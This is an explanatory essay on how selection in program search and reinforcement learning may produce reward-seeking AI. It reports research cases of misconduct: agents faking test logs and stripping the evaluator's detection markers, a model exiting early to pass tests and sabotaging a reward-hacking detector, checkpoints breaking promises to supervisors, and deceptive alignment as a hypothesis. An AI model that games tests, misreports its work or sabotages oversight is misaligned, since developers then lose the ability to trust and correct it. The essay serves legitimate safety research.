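Lee Altenberg applied the Price equation to genetic algorithms, a family of evolutionary searches, in 1995. The equation's selection term also applies when a program search chooses parents. Any feature that is more common among high-scoring programs becomes more common among the parents, whether or not it contributes to their scores. The program that became Lion carried its unused hyperbolic cosine this way, because every copy of the program included that line even though nothing had selected for it.

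The transmission term matters much more in program search than in Soubki and colleagues' experiments, because each child is a rewritten version of its parent. Suppose selection has raised the share of programs with some feature from 50% to 60%. The language model that writes the next programs adds the feature to a tenth of those that lack it and never removes it, which raises the share to 64%. After 20 such rounds of rewriting, the share will be about 95%, even if the feature is no longer related to the score. Proposers do seem to have such persistent habits. For example, Pelleriti and colleagues found that they tend to write the same lines again after deleting them.

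Rewriting can also give a feature an advantage that a single round of selection doesn't reveal. In genetic programming, for example, padding protects a program's children without raising the program's own score. Finding such traits requires counting descendants over several rounds.

Luck also matters more when a search keeps few parents. If a search copies just one of the correct answers in the original example, chosen at random, the trait has a 60% chance of being in every copy and a 40% chance of being in none. The average over many searches is still 60%, as the equation requires. Hill Sampling is exposed to this kind of luck because it starts each round from a single program. Reinforcement learning is less exposed because each update draws on many answers. Reflection AI's formula is also unlikely to work for program search without changes, since it describes how training adjusts one model's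 probabilities.

To find out whether a feature helps, researchers can change that feature alone and see what happens, which is easier in a program than in a trained model. Soubki and colleagues recount how the biologist Malte Andersson ran this kind of test in 1982 on widowbirds, whose males have very long tails. He cut feathers from some males and glued them to the tails of others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. The experiment suggests that the long tail itself helped, at least with mating, although Soubki and colleagues present it as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it.

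The equivalent for a program is to delete a line and rerun the tests. Developers could discover this way that the hyperbolic cosine in Lion does nothing. This is a designed experiment, and it usually takes very little compute. Testing a training recipe this way takes far more, and a developer without enough compute for the ablations will have to keep all the changes without knowing which ones matter.

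## Whether selected systems come to pursue the score itself

Selection can teach a model a narrow habit, such as copying hints, because it happened to earn reward. It might also teach the more general strategy of working out what the evaluator rewards and doing that. The two can look the same during training but lead to very different behaviour once the evaluator changes or nobody is scoring.

### Four possible outcomes

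Suppose a developer trains a coding model by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. The developer wants software that works, and the tests are a rough measure of that. The model could end up pursuing any of these:

| What the model pursues | If a test contains a mistake | If nobody will grade the work |
|---|---|---|
| The intended aim, software that works | It writes correct code and reports the mistake | It writes correct code |
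| Habits that happened to score well | It does whatever usually worked | It does whatever usually worked |
| The score | It writes code to satisfy the faulty test | Hard to predict, since there is no score to pursue |
| Another aim, which scoring well serves | It satisfies the faulty test while graders have power over it | It pursues the other aim |

While the tests are accurate, all four models can write the same programs and get the same scores, so selection can't separate them. "Pursue" here only describes behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use "motivation" in a similarly loose way, counting even a preference for closing open brackets. Their model predicts which patterns of thinking a trained system will have from how far each pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected and how likely the pattern was before selection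 began. If all four aims lead to the same scores, which one a system ends up with depends on how likely each was at the start.

Selection would also favour several aims other than pursuing the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that leads directly to high reward, and that the same reasoning supports some similar goals. For example, a model might aim to be the version that developers deploy, which would give it a strong reason to score well during training.

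### What human evolution suggests

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky explains this by saying that organisms carry out adaptations that worked in the past. A taste for sugar and fat helped people when both were scarce, and it still makes them eat chocolate even though the taste no longer helps them.

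Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied this to AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Natural selection produced people who plan towards things like comfort and friendship, which differ from its "objective". Hubinger and colleagues warn that training could likewise produce a model that plans skilfully towards an aim its developers never chose. If that model understood its situation, it might behave well during training so that its developers would not change the aim. This behaviour, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, is an example of the last outcome in the table.

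Simple AI systems have learned unintended aims. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influenced how the agents behaved there.

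Some researchers think evolution is a poor guide to how people will develop AGI. Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that evolution searched over learning algorithms, and each brain then did its own learning. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, because a search like evolution's would have to train every candidate from scratch.

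Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related argument. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training was improving them, as human abilities did once culture took off. Pope argues that human progress sped up suddenly because culture let people pass on what they learned during their lives, nearly all of which had previously been lost when they died. Training already stores what a model learns in its weights, so AI has no similar loss to overcome.

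*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that this is misleading about evolutionary history, because many animals do pass on what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn tool use from their mothers. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to the standard of proof, because hardly any argument from precedent would survive if people couldn't cite a precedent once its mechanism was understood and differed from the new case.

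Pope and Byrnes are right that ordinary training differs from evolution in how it shapes a system's aims. Evolution could change a person's values only indirectly, through genes that shape how a brain learns, while training adjusts the same weights that produce a model's decisions. The analogy to evolution fits better when an outer search selects learning rules, as in Clune's AI-generating algorithms. Evolution is still relevant to ordinary training as an example of strong selection for one thing producing an intelligent system that pursues other things, but a single example can't show how often that happens.

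The comparison with evolution might also make reward-seeking look less likely than it is. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have pursued it deliberately, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins.

### Reward hacking and how it spreads

Seeking reward requires some idea of a score, but reward hacking does not. The evolved circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers was a reward hack, even though a handful of transistors can't pursue a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could likewise learn one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general tendency to seek reward. A model that does seek reward may still do perfectly good work.

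The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, shows how a hack can survive selection. Some of its agents claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and one produced a fake log of the results. When its developers asked it to fix this problem, one agent got a high score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect false claims, without solving the problem. A language model wrote the edit, so it may have involved some reasoning about the score, but the search would have kept a random edit with the same effect.

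Hacking can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit with a success signal before the tests ran. Around the time the model learned to cheat, evaluations showed that it also misbehaved more in other ways, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

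When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. So the spread of misbehaviour seems to depend partly on whether the model associates cheating with other bad conduct. A model trained on human writing learns that association, and permission weakens it. Højmark and colleagues note that this remedy is only partial, because later work found that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

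*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recreated the experiment with publicly available programming-contest problems, deliberately left open to similar cheats, and reproduced part of the effect.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is harder to detect than hacking, because a model that pursues a high score and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader (the evaluator that scores a model's outputs) rewards the intended behaviour. Models sometimes mention graders in their reasoning, but such mentions are an unreliable sign of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

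Their solution was to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows:

1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one of two options and another authority, such as users, prefers the other.
2. A language model turns this into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles and company memos.
3. The researchers train a copy of the model on the documents.
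4. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
5. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each chooses a given option.

Most of the options were trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it and chose the style that users preferred.

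The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is how often a model chooses an option when it believes the grader prefers it, and *p*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the other authority prefers it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other authority's. Højmark and colleagues needed two opposing authorities because a model that learns only one authority's preference may assume the others share it. In early trials, a model trying to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

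To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. For the model trained to please users, which had learned its role least well, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to users.

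Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and European law, changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents in general.

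They also used documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The gaps follow from the formula above:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
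|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87%, though alarming, is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. Most of the difference came from the other condition, in which believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise 91% of the time. This honesty would be useful, but it might disappear if the model stopped believing that anyone was checking for it. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar pattern.

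Training that rewards cheating had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. For one choice of programming style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss seems to have learned something more general than that trick.

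### The failed replication on Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from one training run at one company, so replications matter a lot. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Olmo may really be less of a reward-seeker. OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning on o3, and a weaker model may be worse at working out what a grader will reward. Kimi's small gaps show that the effect can vary a lot even between models that have learned to cheat.

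The method could also have missed an effect that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean the settings were wrong. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task even though they could answer direct questions about them. Højmark and colleagues also retrained all of o3's weights, while vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. That difference can't be the whole explanation, since adapters worked for Højmark's team on gpt-oss.

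Researchers could separate these explanations by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader and checking whether the method detects it. If the method does, the null result is good evidence that the amount of reinforcement learning Olmo received need not produce much reward-seeking; otherwise, the null result means little.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model can score perfectly without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good answer for every training task. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a simplified mathematical model to examine when training would favour reward-seeking anyway. In it, some of an AI's attempts at a task begin by reasoning about the grader, and the others rely on a skill specific to the task. Each approach improves with practice, and the one that scores better becomes more common. Both the skills and the habit of reasoning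 about the grader can carry over to similar tasks.

On a single task, reward-seeking can win out over a task-specific skill if it starts out scoring higher and the skill doesn't catch up quickly, or if the two start out equal and reward-seeking improves faster. With many kinds of task, the outcome depends mostly on how well each approach carries over from one task to another.

Suppose a specific skill takes 50 attempts to master and is useless on other kinds of task, while working out what the grader wants takes 400 attempts to master but works on all of them. Suppose also that a fixed 5% of attempts begin by working out what the grader wants. The model then needs 400 / 0.05 = 8,000 attempts in total to master this general skill, and 50*N* / 0.95 to master the specific skills for *N* kinds of task. These totals are equal when *N* is about 152. With more kinds of task, the model masters the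 general skill before it has mastered all the specific ones.

| Attempts that begin with the grader | Kinds of task needed for the general approach to come first |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 8 |
| 5% | more than about 150 |
| 0.5% | more than about 1,600 |

When reward-seeking is rare, making it ten times rarer means training needs about ten times as many kinds of task to favour it. *Physics of RL* finds a comparable relationship in a fuller model, where the shares change during training. In that model, a greater variety of tasks can offset a lower starting rate of reward-seeking. This held in simulations where tasks differed in similarity and difficulty, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills.

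The post's argument depends mostly on those assumptions. A commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If varied training favours whatever works widely, it could strengthen general reasoning skills more than reasoning about graders. The post also assumes that learning a task's specific skill doesn't help with reward-seeking, although knowing what the grader rewards is of little use to a model that can't do the task.

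Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of reasoning into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The Price equation measures how much selection changes a trait. The new framework is meant to identify and measure each training pressure behind the change, so that developers can act on it. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups, so it is more than a thought experiment. However, it is easier to confirm that the framework describes how traits spread than to confirm that more varied training will make a leading company's next model a reward-seeker.

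Varied training is the standard way to correct narrow bad habits, but if the prediction is right, it might also give reward-seekers an advantage over systems with other goals. Moving the coin around during training, for example, teaches an agent to collect the coin instead of running to the right. A reward-seeker, however, can work out what each new task rewards, so more variety would not lower its score.

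### Agents that evolved without a written score

Selection can also work without any written score. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes experiments at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which simulated agents live on a large grid and need food and water to survive and reproduce. A small neural network controls each agent, and its offspring inherit that network with random changes. The agents receive no reward and don't learn during their lives.

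In worlds where food was far from water, agents with good sensors evolved to make long trips between the two. Those with an internal compass, for example, evolved over many generations to travel from the sea to the land and back. Better sensors also affected whether agents evolved to attack each other. In small worlds, useful behaviour often appeared and then vanished because of bad luck or a harmful mutation, while larger populations were more stable.

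These agents come close to Yudkowsky's description of organisms. Their sensors detect things like nearby squares and direction, and a small network with those inputs has no obvious way to represent how many descendants it will leave. It can evolve to walk towards water without pursuing reproduction. The agents still faced strong selection, because the researchers decided where the food and water were and what killed an agent. Designers still influence what succeeds when they leave out a written score, and leaving it out may make unwanted results harder to foresee.

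*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly argues that the selection environment shapes how an agent settles conflicts between its objectives, so matching what that environment rewards is good only if it rewards good conduct. The experiments used small networks, so the results may not apply to large language models.

### The same score with different instructions

Designers can also keep the score fixed and change the instructions. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to improve programs for six tasks, including packing circles and playing the game 2048. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. At the start of every session, the agent read a short statement of values that it could not permanently change.

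The four statements came from a psychological theory of human values. "Openness" told the agent to prefer bold changes, and "conservation" is its opposite in the theory. "Self-enhancement" and "self-transcendence" form another opposing pair. Some runs had no values, and others had an irrelevant text of similar length. There were ten runs for each combination of statement and task. Liang and colleagues report how often one group of runs outscored another on held-out tests, minus how often the reverse happened. These figures convert that into a chance of winning, with ties counted as half:

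| Statement | Chance of outscoring a run with no values |
|---|---|
| Openness | 69% |
| Self-enhancement | 54% |
| Irrelevant text | 47% |
| Self-transcendence | 42% |
| Conservation | about 37% |

Results for single tasks need more caution. Even runs given the irrelevant text did significantly worse on 2048 than runs given no values, and with six tasks there is about a 26% chance of at least one such result by luck. But on a programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. All the conservation programs there kept a column-based search, while all the openness programs adopted other methods. On every task, openness produced longer and more complex programs on average than no values did.

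The score alone didn't determine what the loop produced, especially when the agent had a lot of freedom. On 2048, the differences between statements were less than half as large when the agent could only adjust the settings of a fixed program.

On the programming-contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agent rewrite its values in each session. The differences in score shrank by about two-thirds, and most of the rewritten statements became highly specific to the task. One interpretation is that values drift towards whatever the current task needs unless someone fixes them. But the result is only suggestive, because the agent rewrote its own values and there was no selection between rival statements. And since the study measured programs and scores, it can't show whether a value statement would stop an agent from cheating.

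### Whether blind variation would lead to different aims

The question of aims matters when the candidates are agents or models that make their own decisions. Most searches in this field produce candidates that have no aims, such as packing rules, whether a language model or a random-number generator wrote them.

A random proposer and a language model could give different results under the same score, because selection can only favour what is proposed. Random changes to a small untrained network will almost never produce reasoning about a grader, because the network has no concept of one. Selection would then mostly produce habits, as it did in the Kempner experiments. A language model can reason about graders from the start, so selection can immediately make that reasoning more common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration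 determines which motivations are ever exposed to the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that reinforcement learning can have "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow.

What a system knew before selection started probably matters more than whether the changes to it were blind. When evolution strategies are applied to a pretrained language model, they randomly change weights that already contain everything the model has learned about graders. For small changes, they also move the model in the same average direction as the simplest form of reinforcement learning, because both methods estimate how the average score changes with the weights. If reasoning about the grader raises the score, both methods should strengthen that reasoning.

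Researchers could check this by training copies of one pretrained model to the same score, some with evolution strategies and some with reinforcement learning, and then measuring how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards. A large difference would mean that the way a search produces variation affects the aims of the models it selects.
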